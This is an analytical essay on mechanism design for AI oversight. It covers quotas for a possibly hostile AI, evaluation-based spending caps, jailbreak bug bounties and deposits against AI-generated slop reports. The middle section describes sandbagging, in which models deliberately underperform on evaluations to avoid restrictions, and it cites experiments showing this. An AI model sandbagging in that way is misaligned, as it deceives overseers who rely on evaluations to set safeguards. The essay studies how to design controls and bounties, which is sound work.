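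Suppose first that the developer sets only a quota and does not restrict the AI's information. If it asks for 400 reports, an aligned AI may find all the real ones, for +400, and a hostile AI may select 400 false ones, for −400. A smaller quota shrinks both numbers equally. Fudenberg and Liang prove that the frontier is then a straight line with slope −1, so each unit gained in the best case lowers the worst case by one unit. A developer with η above one half should not use the AI at all if the quota is its only control.

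Restricting the information can raise the developer's value. When η = 5/8, the 400-report quota has a value of −100. The best design sets a quota of 150 and uses information that can establish that a report is real but can never lower the probability that it is real below one third. In the best case, the information identifies 150 reports as certainly real, the AI selects them, and the developer gets +150. The other 750 contain 250 real reports, exactly one third. The worst a hostile AI can do is select 150 of those, 50 real and 100 false, for −50. The weighted value is (3/8) × 150 − (5/8) × 50 = +25.

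In general, when most cases do not merit action, the designer should let the AI see conclusive evidence for acting but may need to withhold strong evidence against acting, because a hostile AI would use that evidence to select the worst cases. When most cases do merit action, the advice reverses.

The paper's closed-form solution also shows where to use the AI. If a fraction *p* of a group merits action, the designer should rely on the AI there only when

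η < 1 / (1 + 2|*p* − ½|).

The cutoffs are 0.90, 0.71 and 0.56 for groups in which 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10 of cases merit action, respectively. As designers become more cautious, they should therefore withdraw the AI first from the groups where the right decision is already fairly clear. In the 1/10 group, the lower bound cannot exceed 10%, so a hostile AI can always fill its quota so that at least nine in ten of the cases are wrong.

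These results depend on which controls the designer has. In an earlier version of the paper, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) had the AI report how the information relates to the outcome, and the designer acted on that report without a quota. The best design in that setting was to reveal attributes that identify rare groups with a high need for treatment. If an attribute separates 1% of a population from the rest, and only a quarter of the population needs treatment, a hostile AI can cause at most that 1% to be treated wrongly. The 2026 version shows that a designer who can also set quotas does at least as well.

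The model can include a large loss if the designer knows its size. If a right action gains $120 and a wrong one loses $10,000, the designer should act only when the chance of being right exceeds 98.8%.

### Abilities that an agent can hide but not fake

The developer in that model never tries to find out what kind of AI it has. In practice, AI companies run evaluations and use the scores to decide what a model may do. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) treats such evaluations as reports that the AI makes about itself. The paper, which UK AISI's Alignment Project supported, also covers AI agents that score or monitor one another.

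In the single-agent framework, the agent's type consists of what it can do, what it wants, what it believes and what it will be able to observe. The agent reports a type, and the mechanism responds with a recommended plan and a schedule of rewards for each action. The agent then observes something about the situation and acts. A reward of minus infinity represents a prohibition, so the framework covers both payments and permissions.

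Incentive compatibility here requires the agent to report its type honestly and follow the plan. The designer has to check both conditions together, because an agent might pretend to be weak and then do something no weak agent could do.

A model can fail a test on purpose, but it cannot pass a test that is beyond its ability. With three levels of ability there are six possible false reports, and the designer can ignore the three that overstate ability because they are not feasible. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a revelation principle still holds under this restriction. Anything a mechanism can achieve in equilibrium can also be achieved by a mechanism in which the agent reports its type directly and finds it optimal to be honest and obedient.

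They interpret reports broadly to include a model's record during a trial period and its behaviour in training. The model does not need to understand the game it is in. If developers retrain models whenever they catch misconduct, only the kinds they miss will remain.

### When evaluations reveal a biased model

AI researchers use the term sandbagging for deliberate underperformance in evaluations. Suppose an AI agent buys computing time for an audit. The audit needs between $0 and $1,000 worth, with every amount equally likely, and only the agent sees how much. The developer's loss is the square of the gap between spending and need. The agent wants to spend a fixed amount more than the audit needs, and this amount is called its bias. The agent's ability is the largest order it can manage. The developer sets a spending cap that depends on the agent's evaluation score.

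If the developer knew the bias, it could find the best cap by weighing two effects. Raising the cap slightly helps when the audit needs more than the cap, but hurts when the audit needs less and the agent would spend up to the cap anyway. These effects balance when the cap is $1,000 minus the bias. If the agent can't manage orders that large, the developer doesn't need to set a cap below what the agent can manage.

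The table applies this rule to two of the bias patterns that Bergemann and colleagues use, converted to dollars.

| Largest order the agent can manage | Bias, if it falls with ability | Best cap | Bias, if it rises with ability | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $300 | $500 | $100 | $500 |
| $750 | $200 | $750 | $200 | $750 |
| $1,000 | $100 | $900 | $300 | $700 |

When bias falls with ability, the best cap rises with the score. The strongest agent gains nothing by underperforming, since a lower score brings a lower cap. The weakest agent is the most biased, but a higher cap wouldn't help it because it cannot place an order above $500. The developer does as well as if it had known each agent's ability and bias.

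When bias rises with ability, the strongest agent faces a $700 cap if it is honest and a $750 cap if it scores like the middle agent, so it underperforms. A cap schedule produces honest scores only if the cap never falls as the score rises. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, under this constraint, the developer can do no better than set one cap for everyone, so evaluating the agent adds nothing. If ability is spread evenly between $500 and $1,000, that cap is about $749.

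Bias might also be highest at middling ability. The best schedule then gives a range of middling agents the same cap and raises it for the most capable, because middling agents cannot reach their scores. If agents differ only in bias, no test can tell them apart, and a single cap is again best, provided the biases are not too large. With an average bias of $300 and a standard deviation of $100, the cap is $684, a little below the $700 that would be best if the bias were known to be $300.

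The unfavourable case resembles current practice. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have policies that require stronger safeguards before they deploy more capable models. If those safeguards mean tighter limits on the model, a model whose goals favour freedom has a reason to score badly. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions or the removal of a capability. They also mention a technique that could make concealment harder by adding a little noise to a model to expose hidden abilities. If strong models could no longer pass for weaker ones, the developer could impose the $700 cap after all.

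### What the designer has to know

Neither model is detail-free. Fudenberg and Liang's comes closer, because the designer doesn't have to estimate the probability that the AI is aligned or know how the information relates to the outcome. But the designer must know the exact share of cases in each group that merit action. Suppose only 300 of the 900 reports are real, and the one-third bound still holds. Every report must then look exactly one-third likely to be real, so no information can separate them. The AI must still select 150 reports to meet the quota, and even an aligned AI loses the developer 50. If the quota were a ceiling, an aligned AI could avoid this loss by selecting nothing, but the model uses a fixed number.

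The bounds on the information are harder to obtain. A developer would have to know that nothing in a report's text, including patterns no person has noticed, could reveal that the report is almost certainly false. Fudenberg and Liang treat the bounds as the designer's choice and leave which bounds a real set of inputs would satisfy to later work.

The spending caps require more knowledge. The developer has to know how bias changes with ability, which is close to what it hoped to learn from the evaluation. If bias falls with ability, the developer can set the best caps without knowing how common each level of ability is, but the single cap used when bias rises with ability depends on that distribution too. Getting the direction wrong does limited damage in this example because the agent only ever wants to overspend by $300, so there is nothing like the reviewer's script. An agent with a $300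 bias and a $900 cap causes an average squared error about 17% higher than under the best cap.

The general framework could include the script, but it assumes a known list of every action any agent might take, and the designer is uncertain only about which of those actions a particular agent can take. Bergemann and colleagues leave robustness to unknown actions, in Carroll's sense, to future work. Prohibiting everything outside a permitted list would stop the script even if nobody had imagined it, as long as the developer can block the action or recognise it afterwards. If the developer sees only a $120 result, it cannot tell the script from honest work until the damage occurs.

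## Setting a bounty when finders' costs are unknown

When a developer offers a bounty, people decide for themselves whether to search for flaws. They pay their own costs and earn nothing unless they find one. Since the developer doesn't know those costs, it can't tell how many people a given prize will attract. If the prize is too low, nobody searches, and the developer may mistake the lack of reports for a sign that its system is safe.

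### What AI developers pay

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get a model past its safeguards on a whole set of forbidden questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 in April to the first person to clear all five biosafety questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 and made the programme private and ongoing. The company may make smaller awards for partial success, at its discretion. It vets applicants and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) also offered a fixed second prize of $10,000 to the first team to answer every question using several methods instead of one.

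OpenAI's public safety bounty covers other problems, such as harmful actions by AI agents. In *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks and requires some agent failures to be reproducible at least half the time. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for a report that describes a severe, consistently reproducible problem and recommends a remedy. OpenAI decides whether to pay and how much.

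Anthropic's top reward for a universal jailbreak rose from $15,000 in August 2024 (Anthropic, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*) to $25,000 in May 2025 (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, puts it at $35,000. Participants need an invitation or a successful application, and must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

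Such bounties were rare until recently. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in July 2025, only Anthropic was paying for universal jailbreaks. DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had no bounty for flaws in their models.

### How a searcher decides

*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) models how people decide whether to search for a flaw when a developer offers a bounty. The developer invites *n* people. Each person has a fixed cost of searching that only that person knows, and *F*(*c*) is the probability that this cost is *c* or less. A flaw exists with probability μ, and if it does, each searcher independently finds it with probability *q*. If several people find the flaw, one of them, chosen at random, receives the prize *v*. Real bounties usually pay the first finder, which is equivalent if everyone is equally quick.

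Everyone faces the same expected prize, so people search if their costs are below a single cutoff *c*\* and stay away if their costs are above it. The cutoff follows in four steps.

1. Each invited person searches with probability *F*(*c*\*), and so finds an existing flaw with probability *qF*(*c*\*). The probability that at least one person finds it is *P* = 1 − (1 − *qF*(*c*\*))ⁿ.
2. If anyone finds the flaw, exactly one person wins the prize. Before people learn their costs, they all have the same chance of being the winner, which is *P*/*n*.
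3. Only searchers can win, so a person who does search wins with probability *P*/(*nF*(*c*\*)).
4. A person whose cost is exactly at the cutoff breaks even: *c*\* = *v*μ*P*/(*nF*(*c*\*)).

A higher cutoff means more rivals, which lowers the chance of winning. The right-hand side therefore falls as the cutoff rises, so only one cutoff solves the equation.

### Why only the lowest cost matters in a large programme

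Suppose the developer opens the programme to more and more people. If the cutoff stayed above the lowest cost in the population, a fixed share of an ever larger crowd would search, and their combined costs would eventually exceed the prize. The cutoff must therefore fall towards the lowest cost, *c*ₘᵢₙ. The expected number of searchers settles at a value κ that solves

*c*ₘᵢₙκ = *v*μ(1 − e^(−*q*κ)),

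and the searchers find an existing flaw with probability 1 − e^(−*q*κ).

The distribution *F* no longer appears in the equation. People with high costs stay out, so the developer doesn't need to know how many of them there are or how high their costs are. Gersbach and his co-authors credit Archak and Sundararajan (2009) with a similar result for contests in which people choose how much effort to put in.

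In one example, the prize is $25,000, there is a 50% chance that a flaw exists, and each searcher has a 10% chance of finding it if it does. If the lowest cost is $500, the equation becomes 500κ = 12,500(1 − e^(−0.1κ)), and κ is about 22. Those 22 people find an existing flaw 89% of the time. Each has a 2% chance of winning $25,000, which is worth the $500 cost of searching. The model assumes people are indifferent to risk, but many would not spend $500 of their time on a 2% chance of winning.

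If the lowest cost is $2,000, nobody enters. Even a person with no rivals would expect only 25,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 = $1,250.

The table shows how large a programme must be before the distribution of costs stops mattering. It compares two populations with the same lowest cost, each with costs spread evenly over its range.

| People invited | Costs from $500 to $1,500 | Costs from $500 to $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
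| 100 | 15 search, 78% success | 12 search, 69% success |
| 1,000 | 21 search, 88% success | 20 search, 87% success |
| No limit | 22 search, 89% success | 22 search, 89% success |

The two populations give almost the same result with 1,000 people, but with 100 the developer still needs to know something about the whole range of costs. The vetted programmes may be closer to 100 people. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports 183 active participants in one of the company's bounties.

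*Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) shows, for the same kind of model, that inviting more people can even reduce the chance of success. Suppose everyone's cost lies between $1,000 and $1,010. If the developer invites five people, all five search, and they find an existing flaw 41% of the time. If it invites an unlimited crowd, slightly fewer than five people search on average, and the number varies randomly, which lowers the success rate to 37%. A crowd of any size is certain to succeed only if some people can search at no cost to themselves, for example because they enjoy it.

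*Crowdsearch* also shows that, for a given budget, a single prize gives the highest chance that someone finds the flaw. A developer that is free to choose the size of the prize loses nothing by offering only one. The model doesn't include partial finds, though, so these results aren't evidence against OpenAI's smaller awards for them.

### Choosing the prize

The result for large programmes means that the developer does not need to know the distribution of finders' costs. The payment rule is still not detail-free, because the developer has to estimate the lowest cost, the chance that a flaw exists and the chance that a searcher finds it.

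Anthropic's 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months, or about 16 hours each. If their time was worth $30 an hour, a search cost about $500, and at $120 an hour it cost about $2,000. These are averages, and the model uses the lowest cost, but both figures in the example still seem realistic.

Suppose finding the flaw is worth $1 million to the developer and the chances are the same as before. If someone finds the flaw, the developer gains $1 million minus the prize. Its expected gain is that amount multiplied by the chance that a flaw exists and someone finds it.

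| Prize | Lowest cost $500 | Developer's gain | Lowest cost $2,000 | Developer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 22 search, 89% success | $435,000 | nobody searches | $0 |
| $50,000 | 50 search, 99% success | $472,000 | 5 search, 37% success | $176,000 |
| $134,000 | 134 search, almost certain success | $433,000 | 32 search, 96% success | $416,000 |

The best prize is about $46,500 if the lowest cost is $500 and about $134,000 if it is $2,000. A developer that can't tell which is true should lean towards the larger prize. If it offers $134,000 and the lowest cost turns out to be $500, it gains $39,000 less than with a $50,000 prize. If it offers $50,000 and the lowest cost is $2,000, it gains $240,000 less than with the larger prize. These figures leave out the cost of reading reports, which grows with the crowd.

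A prize can also stop attracting searchers because the system has improved. If the chance that a flaw exists drops from 50% to 20%, even a searcher with no rivals expects only $500 from the $25,000 prize, so someone whose cost is $500 gains nothing by searching. To keep people looking, a developer has to raise the prize as flaws become rarer or harder to find, unless better tools lower the cost of searching at the same rate.

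The model leaves out people who search for flaws to exploit them. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) treats software bounties as a race between these attackers and people who report what they find. In that paper's model, the best bounty depends on how much a severe flaw would cost the vendor, how much attackers could gain from it, and how much reputation an honest finder earns. The non-disclosure agreements in AI bounties probably reduce the reputation a finder can earn, so the bounty would have to be larger to compensate. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* also finds that a private programme should invite fewer people than the number of attackers it expects, but should invite more as that number grows.

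### Planting a flaw to attract searchers

Gersbach and colleagues suggest that a developer with a limited budget can also attract people by hiding an artificial flaw in the system and paying for its discovery, as well as for real flaws. Finding the planted flaw is worth nothing to the developer, but it gives people a reason to search because it certainly exists and the developer can make it easy to find. Some of them may then find a real flaw.

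In the example with a lowest cost of $2,000, a $25,000 prize attracted nobody. Suppose the developer instead offers $10,000 for a real flaw and $15,000 for a planted one that every searcher will find. The number of searchers then solves

2,000κ = 5,000(1 − e^(−0.1κ)) + 15,000(1 − e^(−κ)).

About nine people search, and they find an existing real flaw 59% of the time.

The developer could have attracted the same nine people with a prize of about $60,600 for the real flaw alone. Its average payout would be just under $18,000 either way, because in a large programme the prizes only cover the searchers' costs. The planted flaw therefore reduces the amount the developer has to promise, but not what it spends on average. Gersbach and colleagues prove that planting helps only when the developer wants more people to search than its whole budget could attract with prizes for real flaws alone. This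 is more likely when a find is very valuable, when real flaws probably exist, or when the budget is small.

A developer needs to plant only one flaw. With two, a dollar of prize money attracts more searching when it is attached to the flaw that is easier to find, because that prize is more likely to pay out. The developer can therefore move the money from the harder flaw to the easier one and keep the same number of searchers and the same average payout, without promising more money.

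The model assumes that the same search covers both planted and real flaws. If people can look only for the easy planted flaw, the developer pays $15,000 and learns nothing about real ones. The model also assumes that people report whatever they find. Putting the whole budget on the planted flaw attracts the most searchers in the model, but a person who then found a real flaw would earn nothing for reporting it and might sell it instead.

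A planted flaw can also show whether anyone is looking, which may be useful even to a rich developer. In the $500 example, 22 people search, and if none of them reports a flaw, the chance that one exists falls from 50% to about 10%. If nobody searched, the chance is still 50%. The developer sees no reports in either case, but if someone has reported an easy planted flaw, it knows that at least one person searched. Gersbach and colleagues add that interest in a programme usually fades after launch, and that planting a new flaw could revive it. They also suggest that finding the flaw could help to identify serious participants among the many who send in invalid reports.

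### What it would take to plant a flaw in an AI system

Participants need a way to check that the planted flaw is real. A developer could promise a planted flaw that doesn't exist, or say that a genuine discovery was the planted one and pay the smaller prize. Gersbach and colleagues describe several remedies for software:

- A notary can confirm in writing that the developer planted a flaw.
- The developer can send participants encrypted copies of the original and altered code before the search. A trusted third party generates the keys and gives participants the ones they need to read the copies once the search is over.
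- The developer can publish a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the altered code without revealing it, and open it at the end.
- A zero-knowledge proof can convince participants from the start that the flaw exists without showing them where it is. This is technically demanding, although the developer can choose a flaw that suits the available tools.

These remedies are for program code, where a developer can alter one block and later restore it. A trained model has no separate block for each behaviour, so a weakness added by training might spread to other topics or be hard to remove. Leaving a gap in a filter outside the model, and only in a test copy, would be safer. Anthropic has already run bounties on systems it had not yet released.

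The gap would have to expose something harmless, such as an invented fact that the filter is supposed to block. The developer would need to check that the filter was still as strong on dangerous topics. The developer would also need to measure how hard the gap was to find by having its own staff each try several times, because an AI system may respond differently to the same input. The invented fact would have to look like the real targets, or participants would search only for the invented fact.

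A commitment could work much as it does for software. Before the programme opens, the developer would commit to a description of the gap, an exact copy of the filter and a test that reveals the gap, then publish all three at the end. A notary or outside auditor could do the same job if the developer didn't want to publish its filter. A zero-knowledge proof seems much less practical, at least if it had to cover the workings of a large model.

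### Are the payouts too low and the decisions too opaque?

According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, OpenAI's public safety bounty had rewarded only six reports when the post appeared, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the programme's minimum. The author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust, but adds that too few people may know about the programme, or OpenAI may be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. The author argues that outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't explain which reports it accepts and why.

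A low average payment is weak evidence that a bounty is stingy, since most of the accepted reports may have been minor. Shortly after the safety bounty opened, DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's separate security bounty had rewarded 417 flaws and paid $590.95 on average, though the best findings could earn far more. The maximum reward matters more to someone deciding whether to start a difficult search. A $7,500 reward is worth $375 to a searcher with no rivals, given the chances used in this section's examples, so a search that costs $500 isn't worthwhile.

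Unclear rules discourage searchers just as a smaller prize does. If people expect a developer to pay for only three in five valid reports, a $25,000 prize attracts as many searchers as a reliable $15,000 prize would. In the $500 example, the number of searchers falls from 22 to about nine, and their chance of finding an existing flaw falls from 89% to 58%. A developer that pays fairly could publish its decisions to attract more people without raising the prize.

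The post recommends publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports, with the reasons and amounts. It also recommends making private programmes easier to enter and setting the reproducibility threshold well below 50%, because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

The developers have reasons for some of these restrictions. Anthropic limited its 2025 programme to invited researchers so that it could respond to reports promptly. OpenAI can use its discretion to reward harmful flaws that its published categories do not cover. Secrecy can also protect users while a developer works on a fix, although Gal-Or and colleagues point out that it leaves them unaware of the danger for longer. The post allows for some secrecy by asking developers to leave out details that would help attackers.

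*OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI raised its security bounty rewards for flaws of at least medium severity, and that the middle of the range rose more than fourfold on average. The increase may have been a response to the earlier concerns about pay. An exceptional finding can now earn $100,000 before bonuses. The new rates do not apply to the safety bounty. OpenAI also applied them to reports it had not yet paid for, and topped up awards from the previous 30 days. If a company does this every time it raises its rates, finders have less reason to hold back a report while they wait for a higher reward.

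## Keeping a bounty usable when worthless reports are cheap

A prize that attracts genuine searchers also attracts people who have found nothing, and the developer has to read their reports before rejecting them. Software bounties provide the best evidence on this problem, because AI tools made bug reports easy to write and several projects published the results.

### What happened at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations. From 2019 the project paid outsiders who reported security flaws, from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, reports on a talk by Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer. Stenberg estimated that one report in six used to describe a real security flaw, but that by early 2026 the figure was one in 20 or 30.

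The project had seven people to read these reports. According to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), each report occupied three or four of them for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. When one report in six is real, the team spends 9 to 72 hours for each real flaw, and at the 5% rate of early 2025 it spends 30 to 240. curl had paid just over $90,000 for 81 flaws, or about $1,100 each. If the team's time is worth $50 an hour, reading reports at the 5% rate costs at least $1,500 per real flaw, which is more than the average reward.

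Some of the reports were elaborate fakes. One from May 2025 included a record of an invented debugging session and described a fault in a function that did not exist. Stenberg added a form to ask reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day.

At the end of January 2026, curl announced the end of its bounty and moved its reporting from the bounty platform HackerOne to GitHub. The number of reports dropped substantially, although Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, suspected that the move was part of the reason. curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without a reward. By April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and 15% to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities, at least as many as in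 2024.

Removing the reward cannot explain all of this recovery, because AI models improved in the same months. Almost every report in April still involved AI, and people from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg that they were seeing the same trend, which curl's decision could not have caused in those projects. Projects can also attract bad reports without offering money. An audience member at Stenberg's talk said that reports to their project had risen by 600%, though it had never had a bounty.

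Worthless reports remained a problem for Google, which stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty from 1 October 2026. It cited a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, adds that Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Later that October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports to curl had practically ended in the spring. Google was still paying for reports and curl was not. This is consistent with money attracting worthless reports, but the two programmes differ in too many other ways to show that payment caused the difference.

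### When the reports are correct

A bounty can also fail because it receives too many valid reports. The Internet Bug Bounty had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012 for work on open-source software, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. It stopped taking submissions on 27 March 2026. The programme had spent 80% of its rewards on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them, and HackerOne said AI-assisted research had upset the balance between the two. Node.js, a widely used platform for web applications, had relied on this money since 2016 and had to suspend its own rewards.

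Duplicate reports add to the load, since people who run the same AI tools on the same code find the same flaws. The computer scientist Donald Knuth pays $2.56 to the first reader who finds an error in certain of his books (Newsroom America, *THE CAT ANOMALY #7*, 2026). In his notice *Moratorium* (2026), he said he would not look at reports sent after 25 November until he had posted updated lists of known errors. He was receiving reports faster than he could read them, and a random sample showed that the vast majority of recent ones repeated earlier reports.

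curl has tried to ration its attention. It refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, and Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, reported no emergencies, though he could not yet say whether attackers had benefited. By October the project was receiving about ten reports a day at the worst times, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October 2026. Two days later it began to handle reports of low and medium severity in public. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws, but he hopes that more people will share the work.

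### How a deposit screens out guesses

Suppose someone has a possible flaw and believes there is a chance *p* that it is valid. Reporting it costs *s* in time and tools. A valid report earns a reward *v*, and an invalid one forfeits a deposit *d*, which valid reporters get back. Reporting pays on average if

*pv* − (1 − *p*)*d* − *s* > 0, which gives *p* > (*s* + *d*)/(*v* + *d*).

The right-hand side is the bar that a reporter's confidence has to clear.

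| Reward | Cost of reporting | Deposit | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $200 | none | 20% |
| $1,000 | $1 | none | 0.1% |
| $1,000 | $1 | $100 | 9.2% |
| $1,000 | $1 | $249 | 20% |
| $25,000 | $1 | $100 | 0.4% |
| $25,000 | $1 | $6,250 | 20% |

When a report took $200 worth of work, people had a reason to check their findings first. At $1 per report, someone who sends a thousand guesses makes money if two of them are right. The deposit restores much of the incentive to check, and people whose reports are right get it back. With a $1,000 bounty, someone certain of a flaw nets $800 when the report costs $200 to write, and $999 when it costs $1 and requires a deposit.

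The bar cannot fall below *d*/(*v* + *d*), however low the cost of reporting becomes, and the developer chooses both *v* and *d*. The developer therefore doesn't need to know what a report costs to write, which AI tools keep changing, so a deposit is close to detail-free in this respect.

The developer needs to know its triage costs to decide what chance of being valid makes a report worth reading. At $50 an hour, curl's 1.5 to 12 hours of triage cost $75 to $600 per report. If a valid report is worth $10,000 after the reward, the team should read any report with a chance of being valid above 0.75% at the lowest triage cost, or 6% at the highest. With a $1,000 reward and a $1 cost of reporting, deposits of about $7 and $63 would discourage reports below those thresholds. A $249 deposit would turn away many reports worth reading.

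The reward in the formula includes cash and anything else the reporter values, such as public credit. If someone values credit at $50, a report that costs them $1 is worth sending when it has more than a 2% chance of being accepted, even without a cash reward. This may help explain why curl still received hundreds of reports after it stopped paying.

A deposit also screens people by how likely they think their report is to succeed, and Stenberg thought that many of those who sent worthless reports sincerely wanted to help. Someone who believes a report has a 50% chance of success when the true chance is 2% will pay the $100 deposit and lose $79 on average. The loss may discourage them from sending another report, but the developer still has to read the first one.

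The effect of a deposit depends heavily on which reports forfeit it. In November 2026, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The curl team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and dismissed four (Stenberg 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Suppose a person had sent these reports for a reward of $1,000 for each vulnerability, and every other report had forfeited its deposit. Any deposit above about $124 would have made the batch unprofitable to send, and curl would have lost 36 useful bug reports as well as the five vulnerabilities. If only the four dismissed reports had forfeited their deposits, a $100 deposit would have cost the sender an average of about $9 per report.

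The standard can also change. curl had recently raised its requirements for what counts as a minor vulnerability, so a reporter could have lost a deposit on a finding that would have earned a reward a few months earlier.

### Stenberg's case against charging

Stenberg considered a refundable fee in 2025 and agreed that it would probably slow bad reports significantly. But he thought it rather hostile for an open-source project that wants to be as accessible as possible. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting such fees, and he did not want to manage money. When curl dropped the reward, he added that charging people across borders is complicated and leads to disputes over returned payments. He considered a fee worse than paying nobody, though he had earlier acknowledged that some highly skilled researchers would lose interest without a reward.

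His practical objections matter less for a large AI developer, which already pays people in many countries and vets applicants to its private programmes. His objection about access still applies. A deposit is an exception to limited liability, and a student may be unable to risk $100, let alone the $6,250 deposit needed to set a 20% bar for a $25,000 jailbreak prize.

A developer that keeps forfeited deposits also earns money by rejecting reports. A reader of Brockmeier's article proposed a $10 fee and remarked that it might be very profitable with so many fabricated reports. To avoid that conflict of interest, the developer could give the money away or let an outsider judge disputed reports. The developer would also have to make few mistakes. If triage staff reject one valid report in five, the 9.2% bar rises to 11.5%, and even a reporter who is certain of a flaw has a 20% chance of losing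 the deposit.

### Whom each rule keeps out

Bounty platforms have tried several kinds of rule, and *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) collects examples from 2023 to 2026. The platform Cantina takes deposits, keeps those attached to spam or low-effort AI reports, and refunds the rest. GitHub requires a working demonstration of each flaw reported in its own products. Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until they have earned a first reward, and Node.js blocks newcomers with no track record on HackerOne.

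| Rule | Bad reports it stops | Genuine finders it may keep out | Bad reports that still arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Guesses by people who know they are guessing | People without spare cash or easy access to banking | Those from overconfident people |
| Proof | Claims with no demonstration | People who would have to attack a live system to prove the flaw | Harmless bugs with a working demonstration |
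| Cap | Bulk submissions from one account | Newcomers with several real finds | Bulk submissions spread over many accounts |
| Reputation | Those from throwaway accounts | Skilled newcomers | Weak reports from established names |
| Vetting | Those from strangers | People without credentials, or unwilling to identify themselves | Weak reports from approved participants |

Requiring a demonstration of each reported flaw used to work partly because producing one took skill and time. Stenberg wrote in October 2026 that producing one is now "just a prompt or two". Developers can still catch invented flaws by running demonstrations automatically, and they can test a reported jailbreak by entering the same prompts again. But a demonstration doesn't show that a problem is important. The 45 reports from Anthropic's scanner came with material for reproducing the problems, and the team still classed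 most of them as ordinary bugs.

Strict demands for proof can also lead bounty programs to reject serious findings. Oyama and colleagues mention a case in which the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, and triage staff closed the reports without a reward because they wanted evidence of exploitation that GitGuardian could have obtained only by carrying out an attack.

A reputation score works like a deposit, but someone with a new account has no reputation to lose. HackerOne adds 7 points for a report that leads to a fix and subtracts 5 for one it marks as not applicable. Someone who cares only about points should therefore send a report only when its chance of success is above 5/12, or about 42%.

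Reputation may also affect how reviewers judge a report. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, studied 9,942 published HackerOne reports and trained a model to predict which ones reviewers would reject. Among the reports the model marked as invalid, reviewers had accepted 59% of those from high-reputation reporters and 31% of those from low-reputation ones. Experienced reporters may have better evidence that was unavailable to the model, such as videos. But if the gap is partly due to leniency, a programme that admits only established reporters will pay for some weak reports while excluding better ones from newcomers.

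Vetting is the most thorough of these rules and the one AI developers already use for their largest jailbreak prizes. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes a compromise in which GitHub runs a public and a private programme side by side. A newcomer could then earn a place in the private programme through good work in the public one.

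### When a smaller crowd costs more than it saves

These rules all make participation harder for people who report flaws but don't affect attackers who never use the platform. Oyama and colleagues add this asymmetry to Gal-Or and colleagues' model, in which researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. Researchers join until the expected gain from searching just covers the burden of the rules. The company pays for breaches, rewards and triage, and its triage bill grows in proportion to the total amount of searching.

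In the main example, stricter rules raise the burden on each researcher from about 0.13 to 0.175 in the model's units of money, and the number of researchers falls from about 26 to 9. Those who remain search about 17% harder, but total searching falls by 60%, and attackers win more races. If triage is free, the company's costs rise from 13.1 to 14.3. The stricter rules break even when triage costs 0.211 per unit of searching, and at 0.4 they save the company about 1.05.

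The break-even point falls from 0.211 to 0.118 when the loss per breach drops from 30 to 10, so companies that lose more from a breach need a heavier triage burden before such rules benefit them. In the main example, a company that adjusts its reward whenever the rules change never gains from them, because it could have reduced the number of participants itself by offering less. Oyama and colleagues doubt that companies have this much control in practice, since the surge in reports followed the spread of AI tools rather than a rise in rewards.

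The model includes no worthless reports, so it omits the main benefit of anti-spam rules. Every report comes from a genuine search and costs the same to process. The numbers are also illustrative, and the harm is smaller if attackers and researchers mostly look for different flaws. The model does show that a rule can reduce the bills for triage and rewards and still leave the company worse off.

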